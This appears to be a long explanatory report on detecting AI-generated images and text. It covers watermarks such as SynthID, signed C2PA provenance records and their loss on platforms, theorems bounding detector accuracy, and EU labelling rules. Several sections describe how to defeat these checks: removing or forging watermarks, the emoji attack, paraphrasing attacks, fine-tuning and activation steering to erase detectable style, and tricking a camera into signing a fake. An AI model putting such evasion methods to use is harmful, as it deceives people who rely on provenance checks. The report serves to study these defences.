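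Training a watermarking system on randomly edited images protects the watermark against random damage, which seldom cancels a signal spread over a whole picture. An attack designed to find the signal damages the watermark far more for the same visible change to the image. Attackers can also accept small flaws in the image that a company selling an image generator can't. Researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, even strong watermarks can be removed.

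### The reverse-engineering dispute

In April 2026, a software developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out how SynthID marks images, and to be able to remove the mark from images or add it to others. Google denied this. According to AIChief, its spokesperson Myriam Khan told The Verge that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Weatherbed answers the title question of *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* with "Kind of, but not really".

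A tool that fails to remove marks "systematically" may still remove some, so Khan's statement doesn't rule out that the tool sometimes works. The developer's claims were more modest than the headlines suggested. He described SynthID as well designed and said its purpose was to make misuse difficult enough that most people wouldn't bother. AIChief didn't test the tool, but saw no sign that it would let a novice remove or insert marks at will. The dispute is therefore weak evidence that SynthID is broken.

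### False marks on real photographs

Forging a mark is usually harder than removing one, because a forger has to reproduce the signal well enough for the detector to accept it, while someone removing it only has to disturb it. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless forged all seven watermarks they tried, with success rates up to 100%. When Bulychev and colleagues added a second watermark to an already marked picture, the second was almost always perfectly readable, so whoever marked a picture last could appear to be its source.

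Gowal and colleagues describe two defences against forgery. Google trains the encoder to fit each mark to its picture, so a mark copied from one picture shouldn't work on another. A company can also store a compact description, or fingerprint, of every picture its models generate, and accept a mark only if the picture matches a stored fingerprint. But storing billions of fingerprints is expensive, and false matches become more common as the collection grows. A company would probably have to delete old fingerprints eventually, and then it couldn't check the pictures they came from this way.

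A real photograph can also get a genuine mark. Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) announced that Google Photos would add SynthID to photographs that people change with Reimagine, an AI editing feature. Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* reports Google's explanation that the mark can't show whether AI made the whole picture or changed an existing one. A news photograph with an AI-altered sky could therefore test positive even if the rest of it is real.

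The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied that AI had been used, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. Google also acknowledges on its website that in very rare cases the detector can flag a file that never had a mark.

Even rare errors can affect many people. Rijo reports that Google's tools handle about a million checks a day, but the website's documentation gives no error rates. If 900,000 of those files had no mark and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, it would produce 900 false results a day. The true number could be much lower, but Google hasn't published the figures needed to calculate it.

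A false mark on a real photograph may do more harm than a missing mark on a fake one because people have good reason to trust a positive result. Journalists who find no mark know they have to keep investigating. If they find one, they may stop, and a genuine photograph of a crime or a wounded civilian could lose its value as evidence. The person it incriminates could cite Google's detector to claim that the photograph is fake.

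Missing marks probably do more damage in total than false ones, since removing a mark is easier than forging one and many fake pictures never had one. A fake nude or a fraudulent advertisement can hurt its victims before anyone checks it. But if a real photograph is wrongly flagged as AI-generated, anyone relying on it has to defend it against what looks like technical proof. The best defense is evidence from outside the picture, such as the original camera file, other photographs of the same event or people who were there.

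## Signed provenance metadata and what platforms do with it

A signed record attached to a picture is much easier to lose than a watermark, but it can hold far more information, such as which program made the picture, when, and how someone edited it afterwards. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three others began developing the Content Credentials standard in 2021. Google, Meta and OpenAI now belong to the group behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

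### From the generator to the editor

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street, brightens it in Photoshop and posts it online. If every program follows the standard, the record grows in the way that World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* and the newsletter AI Frontiers describe:

1. OpenAI's software writes statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. One field, "digitalSourceType", shows whether the picture came from a camera or from AI.
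2. The software calculates a hash, a short code computed from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash.
3. The software signs the assertions and the hash with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority confirms that the key belongs to OpenAI. C2PA calls the signed package a manifest.
4. When the user saves the brightened picture, Photoshop adds a second manifest describing the edit. It includes a hash of OpenAI's manifest, so nobody can secretly rewrite the earlier history.
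5. Anyone who later receives the file can open it in a checking program, which recalculates the hashes and tests the signatures.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with OpenAI's key signed these statements and that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since, but not that the statements are true. It is still strong evidence that OpenAI's AI made the picture of the flooded street, because OpenAI has no reason to claim this falsely.

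A camera's signature is harder to interpret. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes provenance, a file's history, from authenticity, which includes whether the picture truthfully shows real events. A photograph of a staged scene can have a valid record, and so can a photograph of a screen showing an AI picture, since the camera really did take it. A commentary from the research organisation RAND also warns against overpromising what such records can do for security, according to *Digital Provenance*, an overview by the consultancy Rubinlake.

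The hash may not cover the whole file either. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data out of the hash, which the standard allows so that people can delete their location later. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in one of the phone's pictures, and an officially approved checking program displayed the false location without any warning.

### How the record disappears

The manifest is stored alongside the picture's pixels, so a screenshot, which copies only the pixels into a new file, loses it. Many programs also drop the manifest when they compress a picture or save it in another format. If the manifest survives, its hash no longer matches the altered file. Someone can therefore hide the picture's origin without breaking any cryptography.

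Social media platforms remove many records during upload. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its record contained the words "Created using Generative AI". They then posted it on eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, which was in a description they had to click to open. It called the clip "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

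A company can make a lost manifest recoverable by keeping a copy in a database and hiding a watermark in the picture that points to the copy. If a screenshot strips out the manifest, a checking program can read the watermark and fetch the copy. A program can also use a stored fingerprint of the picture to find the original, though it may find a similar picture instead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and allied agencies call the combination of signed metadata, watermark and fingerprint "Durable Content Credentials".

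*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, modelled 60 combinations of these methods. The Decoder reports that only 20 gave what the researchers call high-confidence authentication. Each of the 20 needed either a valid manifest that matched the file or a watermark that led to a stored manifest, so a fingerprint match alone wasn't enough. A stored manifest can't be recovered if someone removes the watermark, and there is nothing to recover if the signing company never stored one.

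Few viewers benefit from recovery yet. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) says the durable version was only partly in place in April 2026 and depended on the platform.

### Which posts got a label

A platform that reads a picture's provenance record before discarding it can still label the picture. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the standard's main promoters, says that many platforms read the record but sometimes use it only internally. The news site Indicator has twice tested whether viewers see a label.

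In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55% of them. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

For its next audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body for metadata, explained many of the failures by comparing what the generators wrote with what the platforms read. Google and OpenAI attached C2PA manifests. Meta's generator instead put an unsigned tag in ordinary photo metadata, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

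| Platform | Share labelled in March 2026 | What the platform read or missed |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Read OpenAI's and Google's manifests, missed Meta's tag |
| Pinterest | 67% | Read OpenAI's manifests and Meta's tag, missed Google's more complex manifests |
| YouTube | About half | Labelled everything from OpenAI, missed Meta's tag |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's tag |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Read Meta's tag on some images, ignored C2PA |

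A platform would score 67%, as LinkedIn and Pinterest did, if it recognised every post from two of the three generators and each generator had made a third of the posts. LinkedIn might therefore have come close to 100% by reading one more tag. IPTC recommends that AI companies write both the manifest and the simple tag, which would have helped every platform that reads only one.

Some failures began with the generators. Meta's generator left out the manifest, and Google and OpenAI used different versions of the standard. The Washington Post also found that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible mark nor a signed record. Platforms caused other failures. Instagram, for example, ignored C2PA. Indicator also found that the result could depend on the device used to post a file. One possible reason is that an app converts or compresses the picture before sending it.

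Indicator's posts were easy cases because they came from large companies that had promised to mark their output. The platforms would probably label a much smaller share of pictures from people who had deliberately removed the records.

### Checks since the summer of 2026

Several companies, including Meta and TikTok, introduced tools for checking AI content in the summer of 2026, according to EBU Spotlight (2026). In August, Indicator looked for such tools from 13 companies and found them for six. Only one of the six recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

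In the largest check since then, Resemble AI examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands, as reported in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026). It flagged 3,379 files, about one in 11, as containing AI media, and only two of them disclosed it. Resemble AI sells detection software, so it benefits from alarming results, and some of the flags may be wrong. But the figures imply about 37,000 files in total, so even if the software wrongly flagged 1% of those without AI, only about 340 flags would be false and some 3,000 undisclosed uses of AI would remain. Some of those may have been minor edits that needed no label.

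On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending posts by users who fail to label realistic AI images and videos. It had already required such labels, but Hutchinson (2026) notes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that not all creators complied. The penalty gives people who depend on recommendations a reason to label their posts. It has less effect on people whose AI content Instagram can't detect. Instagram concedes that it will sometimes penalise users by mistake, and it allows them to ask for a review.

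### Signing real photographs

To address the problem of missing records, the standard's supporters sensibly propose signing real pictures as well as AI ones. People who want to deceive will avoid signing their fakes, but a photographer who wants others to believe a picture has a reason to keep its record intact. *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* (Ibrahim, 2026) argues that AI systems used for decisions such as insurance claims should rely on pictures signed when taken. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells this technology.

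Signed provenance metadata seems most practical where one organisation controls the whole process. For example, an insurer could ask customers to photograph a damaged car with its own app, which would sign each picture and send it straight to the insurer. No social media platform could remove the metadata along the way, and the insurer could ask for a new photograph if the signature was missing.

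Leica released the first consumer camera that signs its photographs, the M11-P, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Google's Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones now also sign photographs. In October 2026 the British government announced, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, a trial of signed metadata on its own material. But a signed Leica photograph loses its record on most social platforms, just as an AI picture does. Tech Policy Press reports that journalists and technologists at a June 2026 workshop also found the standard hard to use.

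Few published pictures carry signed provenance metadata. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found it in 15 of 6,845 images from websites, or 0.22%. The share had been 0.09% in May 2026, but a rise from 4 images to 15 is too small to show much, and 4 of the 15 came from IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two, and no camera maker had signed any. The count shows that readers can seldom check a news photograph this way, though it doesn't show how many of the other images came from AI.

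Because provenance records are this rare, a missing one is almost no evidence that a picture is AI-generated. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that stripping the metadata from an AI picture would disguise it less well if people treated every unsigned picture as suspicious. That suspicion would be reasonable only if nearly all genuine pictures carried a record and nearly all websites preserved it. Until then, it would cast doubt on millions of ordinary photographs.

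### Nikon's revoked certificate

Signing real photographs also requires cameras that can't be tricked into signing fakes. Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Revoking a certificate marks it as no longer trusted, but this helps only if the software that verifies signatures checks whether the certificate has been revoked.

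Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues checked the image with two officially approved programs. Adobe's reported the signature as valid, and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. Someone who used only Adobe's program would have had apparent technical proof that the fake was a real photograph.

C2PA made the check for revoked certificates optional to protect privacy. The only method it allows is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which could reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would rather have programs download a list of all revoked certificates and check it themselves. This would protect privacy better, but C2PA forbids it.

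A trustworthy date could help separate genuine Nikon photographs from forgeries made after the trick became known. But the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so Golaszewski and colleagues could replace the timestamp without the checking programs detecting the change. Records can also expire. An image from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Expiry matters for election records, which American law requires officials to keep for 22 months.

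Official approval offers limited protection against such faults because it depends largely on what companies report about their own products. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures. Most of the faults look fixable. The January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

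These faults matter less to someone who only wants to know whether ChatGPT made a picture. A forger would gain little from attaching a false "made by AI" record to most pictures, and a person hiding AI use only has to delete the genuine record. The faults matter much more when a court or newspaper treats a camera's signature as proof that a picture is real.

### What a record can reveal about its maker

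Signed records can endanger people who have never used AI. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS, in which a documentary filmmaker records evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. Her distribution partners require editing software that supports C2PA, and she entered her name, email address and country when she installed it. If the software adds those details to the record, the footage could identify her.

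The standard has some privacy protections. C2PA (2025) describes its system as opt-in, and people can remove certain details, such as location, from a record. But the World Privacy Forum found that some details can't be removed. In its own analysis of possible harms, C2PA also warns that removed information "may still be accessible" in some cases and that governments could misuse the system.

Opting out becomes harder if people start to distrust pictures without a record. The filmmaker in the scenario already had to use the software to keep her distributors. A witness to police violence might have to choose between signing a video and having others dismiss it as fake. The World Privacy Forum notes that a missing record can already count against a file in systems that use C2PA to judge trustworthiness.

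Paquin (2025), one of the Microsoft researchers who compared recovery methods, suggests zero-knowledge proofs as a partial remedy. These cryptographic methods prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A newsroom might use one to prove that a photograph came from an approved camera without identifying the camera, which could expose the photographer.

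## What stays detectable as models improve

People can delete signed records and remove watermarks, so much depends on whether AI writing will keep differing from human writing without them. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved how a detector's accuracy depends on the size of that difference. They expected the difference to shrink as models improved, until even the best possible detector became unreliable. Their proof doesn't show that the difference is shrinking, and measurements from 2026 suggest that for most chatbot text it isn't.

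### A limit on every detector

The proof uses a measure called total variation distance, or TV. TV is the largest difference between how often any one property, however complicated, occurs in AI texts and how often it occurs in human texts. If the property with the largest difference occurs in 70% of AI texts and 20% of human texts, TV is 0.5. A TV of 0 means that AI and human texts are statistically identical, and a TV of 1 means that they don't overlap at all.

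"This detector flags the text" is also a property of a text, so the gap between a detector's two rates can't be larger than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Sadasivan and colleagues used this to derive a limit on a detector's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random AI text above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

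If the total variation distance is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. If the distance is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI texts a detector can catch if it wrongly flags 1% of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

Even with a detector that has an AUROC of 0.875, a university that accepted false accusations against 1% of honest students would miss about half of the AI essays. It could catch 90% of them at that rate only if human and AI essays hardly overlapped.

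The argument that detection must get harder rests on the assumption that better models have a smaller total variation distance (TV) between their text and human text. Nobody can measure TV directly for real writing, because there are far too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues therefore tested the assumption on artificial sequences of three tokens. They also tested it on four sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, after sorting its vocabulary into five groups. TV fell as the models grew in both tests. This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, which go through a lot of extra training that GPT-2 never had.

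### Many texts from one source

A small difference becomes easier to see in a larger sample. Suppose that 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts have some trait, so that the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. Someone who judges a single post by this trait will be right 60% of the time. Someone who judges an account by whether most of 101 posts from it have the trait will be right about 98% of the time.

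Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, made this reply to the pessimists, with a social media account as their example. They proved that as long as TV isn't exactly zero, enough samples will bring the AUROC as close to 1 as anyone wants. The number of samples needed grows roughly as

n ∝ (1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − target AUROC))

so a TV half as large requires about four times as many samples. A sample can be as short as a sentence, which helps explain why detectors do better on long texts.

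The basic proof assumes that the samples are independent and that either a person or a machine produced all of them. Real writing often violates both assumptions. Sentences in one essay share a subject and a style, and the owner of an account may write some posts and generate others. Chakraborty and colleagues extended the proof to dependent samples, but detection then requires more samples. If an operator has told the AI to avoid the trait in my example, 101 posts contain little more evidence than one.

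Independence matters even more for people who are wrongly suspected. The proof compares AI writing with human writing in general, but a real account belongs to one person with fairly constant habits. If that person writes like a chatbot, more posts will increase a detector's confidence in the wrong answer. A teacher often has only one essay to judge.

### Watermarks that only the key reveals

The first theorem doesn't rule out reliable detection of watermarks, because the AI's maker deliberately makes the text differ from human text. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation distance (TV) between watermarked and human text can be high even if the AI would otherwise write exactly as people do.

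The mark doesn't have to be noticeable to anyone else. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, designed one that nobody can find without the secret key, even by sending the model many carefully chosen prompts. SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method, doesn't go quite that far, because it always favours the same words after the same four tokens, and outsiders can notice this. Christ and colleagues avoid such repetition as follows:

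1. The model begins its answer with ordinary random choices. The software adds up how unpredictable they were, counting −log₂(p) bits for a token with probability p. A token with a probability of 50% adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 95% adds only 0.07.
2. Once the total is high enough, the model is practically certain never to produce the same passage again by chance. The software combines this passage with the secret key to calculate numbers that look random.
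3. Those numbers determine the words that follow. The detector, which has the key, can recalculate them and check whether the words match.

The guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The guarantee also covers text quality. *SoK*, a 2024 review of watermarking, points out that any quick test that found the marked text worse would also reveal the watermark, which contradicts the proof. The detector has a negligible chance of flagging text written without the key.

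Very short or predictable answers can't carry such a watermark because they contain too little randomness. The watermark is also easy to remove. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which destroys the sequences the detector needs. Christ and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable.

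Images can carry similar watermarks, though with weaker protection so far. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) reports that a motivated attacker could still find its watermark without the key, and that adjusting the watermark to make this harder also makes it less robust. *Reject and Report* (2026) proves undetectability for a newer image watermark that is also meant to make forgeries evident.

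### Why no watermark survives every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a broader result about removal. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without clearly damaging the text or picture. Strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things:

- judge whether a changed version is still as good an answer to the original request
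- make small random changes that keep the quality often enough, and that can gradually lead from one good answer to practically any other.

An attacker can remove a text watermark without having its key or knowing how it works. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the new version if it is at least as good as the last, and repeats this many times. After enough steps, the result is effectively a random good answer. A detector that seldom flags unmarked text can flag only a small share of all good answers, so if its false positive rate is 1%, the attacker's answer has a 99% chance of passing.

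The attack doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student only needs another essay that would get the same grade as the watermarked one. Someone who must keep a particular argument or scene has fewer good versions to choose from, so the theorem is less of a threat to the watermark in those cases.

Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to hold better as models get stronger. This is convincing for judging quality, since checking an answer is usually easier than writing it, and an attacker can even ask the watermarked model to grade each version. It is less clear for making small changes. Swapping a phrase in a news story is easy, but changing one term in a contract or a long computer program may contradict something many pages away, so there may be no series of small edits in which every version works. Better models could make several matching changes at once, so this obstacle will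 probably shrink too. Where only one answer is correct, neither the maker nor the attacker can vary the text, so it can't carry a watermark.

The researchers tried the attack on three text watermarks in Llama 2, a small Meta model. On average, it pushed the detectors' evidence below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and GPT-4 rated the resulting texts only slightly worse than the originals. But the attack is slow, and ordinary rewriting often removes a watermark with much less effort. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that even a fairly weak model that doesn't watermark its output can paraphrase a text until its watermark is gone.

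That claim is reasonable when someone is trying to remove a text watermark. But the theorem doesn't apply to watermarks that only have to survive copying, pasting and a specified amount of editing, and these are enough to catch careless users. A text that has lost its watermark may also still sound like AI, and using another chatbot to rewrite it doesn't fix that.

### What happened as models improved

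If TV had become small, no detector could do well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked general-purpose AI models to judge who had written a document, with no tools or reference texts. On about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the texts that AI had written in full and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts in English. By the first inequality above, TV between the human and AI texts in this collection must be about 0.97 or more.

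The better a model is in general, the better it detects AI text. Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on 860 documents. Accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose was 55% for GPT-4o from 2024, 75% for GPT-5.2 from 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 from 2026. Many of the documents were public and could have been in the models' training data, but accuracy on newer stories was at most 3.4% lower. The hardest texts were those where a person supplied the ideas and AI wrote or polished the words. The best models correctly identified who wrote the prose in only around 80% of these, partly because some versions differed from the human original in just 2% of the words.

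AI text could be getting harder to recognise without detection rates falling, because detectors are improving too. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects separately by having 15 models from three generations write 1,000 texts each and then judge one another's work. Texts from the newest models were harder to recognise. Averaged over all 15 judges, accuracy was 80% on texts by Llama 3.3 and 73% on texts by the newer Claude Opus 4.7. But this effect was much smaller than the improvement in the judges. The oldest models were right 52% of the time, mostly because they called nearly everything human, while the newest were right 94% of the time.

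The useful clues have also changed. *SurfacePrint* (Zhang, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on 17 models released between December 2022 and May 2026. The AUROC of one method, which measures how predictable the words are, was 0.970 on GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 0.870 on GPT-5.4 mini. For a simple classifier that looked only at punctuation, spacing and formatting, it rose from 0.937 to 0.997. Anyone can erase those clues by quickly cleaning up the formatting, so the classifier mainly catches text pasted unchanged from a chatbot.

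### Detectors that go out of date

AI text can differ clearly from human text even when existing detectors miss it. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the results and set each one to wrongly flag 1% of human abstracts.

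| Detector's training | Share of rewrites caught |
|---|---|
| On the same version it had to detect | 99.9% (median of 23 versions) |
| Only on the company's earlier versions | Above 85% for 18 of 20 versions |
| Only on OpenAI's versions before GPT-5, tested on GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Only on Meta's versions before Muse-Glimmer, tested on Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |
| Only on GPT-4, tested on GPT-5 and later versions | At most 0.6% |

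The two collapses coincided with the largest changes in vocabulary between versions. The older detectors did poorly on GPT-5's rewrites because the rewrites differed from what they had learned, not because they were too close to human writing to detect. A detector trained on the rewrites caught nearly all of them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise found that AI essays were relatively easy to recognise when a detector had trained on essays from the same model, and that training on one GPT model's essays often helped detect those from others.

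Retraining on all the versions doesn't fully solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 specialised detectors together and counted a flag from any of them, the combination wrongly flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all the versions kept false positives near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The commercial detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. A journal that relies on last spring's test results may therefore have a detector that rarely flags human writing but misses text from the newest model.

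### Where the house style comes from

A base model is trained to continue text from a huge collection of mostly human writing. Companies then train it further, with selected examples and ratings, to give helpful and polished answers. This post-training moves the model away from the broad range of human writing and towards one way of answering that the company prefers, so even a very capable model can remain easy to recognise.

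In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same openings of human texts, and kept only continuations of similar length. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

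Text from base models can sometimes be distinguished from human writing, though. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) describes a detector trained on text from both kinds of model that was 97% accurate on the base model, slightly less than on the others. Commercial detectors are trained mostly on chatbot text because that is what their customers mostly encounter, which may explain much of Pangram's low figure.

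In principle, AI companies could make their models' writing much harder to recognise. So far their customers have evidently been content with the polished style. If readers grow to dislike it enough, companies will have a commercial reason to train models that write with more variety, and detection from style alone could quickly become less reliable.

### Training the style away

Users can make a model's writing harder to detect themselves by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on texts they choose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had AI models imitate prize-winning authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. When the models received only instructions and examples, the detector Pangram caught 97% of their excerpts. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate version of ChatGPT on the complete works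 of each of 30 authors. Pangram caught 3% of the new excerpts, and GPTZero, another detector, caught none.

Readers with creative-writing degrees strongly preferred the human excerpts to those from AI models that had only been prompted. When the models were fine-tuned, these readers were more likely to choose the AI excerpts, with an estimated probability of 74% for style and 58% for quality. The fine-tuned models used fewer clichés, which had been one sign that the prompted texts were written by AI. Fine-tuning a model and generating enough raw text for a novel typically cost $81 per author, excluding the work of turning that text into a novel.

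The theorem by Sadasivan and colleagues applies well to a model trained to imitate one author, because the human writing in it can be one person's. Such a model has a much narrower target than all human writing and can get closer to it. A detector might do better after training on text from these models, but its developer would need samples from thousands of private models, each with a different style. *When Detection Fails* (2025) found that people also had more trouble recognising social media posts from fine-tuned models, and states that many users probably already fine-tune for style.

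Anand and colleagues removed much of the house style without any retraining. Using only 25 examples, they compared a model's internal activity with that of its base model, then subtracted the typical difference while the model was writing. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, but by less than 6 points for two others. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so users can apply it to a downloaded model but not to ChatGPT or Claude.

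Fine-tuning needn't remove a watermark if the company still runs the model. SynthID-Text acts on the random choice between likely words, whatever their style, so a company could also use it on a fine-tuned model. If Chakrabarty and colleagues' excerpts had been watermarked this way, style-based detectors would still miss almost all of them, but a test with the company's key might identify them.

### Open-weight models without marks

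Open-weight models usually lack this second line of defence, because the software that chooses each word runs on the user's own computer and the user can replace it with a version that adds no mark. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024) is one attempt to solve this problem. But even a watermark that no user could switch off would cover only the models released with it, and people will keep their copies of older ones.

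Most unmarked text from open-weight models is probably still recognisable, because these models also go through post-training. A detector trained on rewrites by Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer caught nearly all of them. It is harder to tell which model wrote a text, so an investigator may be able to establish that AI wrote it without learning whose AI it was. When Desai and colleagues asked leading models to name the company whose model had written a text, the best were right for 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google but for at most 35% of texts by eight other developers. They usually mistook the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 for Claude.

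Someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it on one person's writing avoids both the watermark and most of the house style. No method described so far can be expected to identify a single short text from such a model. A long series of texts could still contain small regularities, as Chakraborty and colleagues' proof implies, but someone would need to train a detector to recognize them. Requiring AI companies to mark their output does not stop this user, and it may make open-weight models more attractive to people who want to avoid detection.

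### Proving that a person is there

A website could ask people to prove that they are human, much as photographers can sign real pictures, instead of trying to recognise every AI. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) proposed digital credentials for this purpose in *Personhood credentials*. In the system that *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes, an issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a credential. The person then shows it to an online service, which learns only that they are human. A zero-knowledge proof can keep everything else hidden. One existing approach identifies people by their iris patterns.

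Such a credential doesn't depend on how well AI writes, so better models don't weaken it the way they may weaken a detector. It is most useful against large numbers of fake accounts. If each person can get only one credential, someone who wants to run 1,000 AI accounts on a forum needs the credentials of 1,000 people.

The burden falls largely on honest users. Somebody has to check everyone who wants to take part, and people without documents, or who don't want a company to scan their eyes, could lose access to ordinary services. An issuer that can refuse or cancel credentials has power over who may speak online, and criminals would have a reason to steal credentials or buy them from people who need money. The promised anonymity is also limited, because a credential can hide a person's name from a website but can't disguise their writing style. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable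 5.2 could identify the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone.

A credential also fails when its owner lets an AI act for them. It proves that a person obtained it, and perhaps that they logged in, but not that they wrote what they then submitted. A few dozen fake responses could have changed who led in the polls Westwood studied, and recruiting that many people to lend their credentials to an AI wouldn't be difficult. A website could require a new iris scan before every message, but the person scanned could still paste in a chatbot's answer.

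## The European Union's marking and labelling rules

Without a legal requirement, companies decide whether to provide watermarks, signed records and honest chatbots. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act makes much of this compulsory. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the article requires disclosure but doesn't restrict what people use AI for. Some duties apply to providers, the companies that supply AI systems, and others to deployers, which use them.

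| Situation | Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person deals directly with an AI | Provider | Tell the person | The AI is obvious |
| A system generates text, images, audio or video | Provider | Add a mark that software can detect | Standard editing, or changes that barely alter the input |
| A system reads emotions or sorts people by their bodies | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | None beyond crime-fighting |
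| A deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that AI made or altered it | Lighter rules for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Published text on a matter of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI wrote or altered it | A human reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility |

Each duty also has an exception for certain legally authorised uses against crime. The information must be clear and reach people by their first contact with the system or content. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*.

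Software that scores job applicants for an employer mostly falls outside Article 50, because applicants neither talk to it nor see its output. Other rules cover hiring decisions made with such software.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain how the Commission interprets each duty. They aren't binding, but in its *EU AI Act Update*, Stephenson Harwood expects them to shape how national authorities enforce the law.

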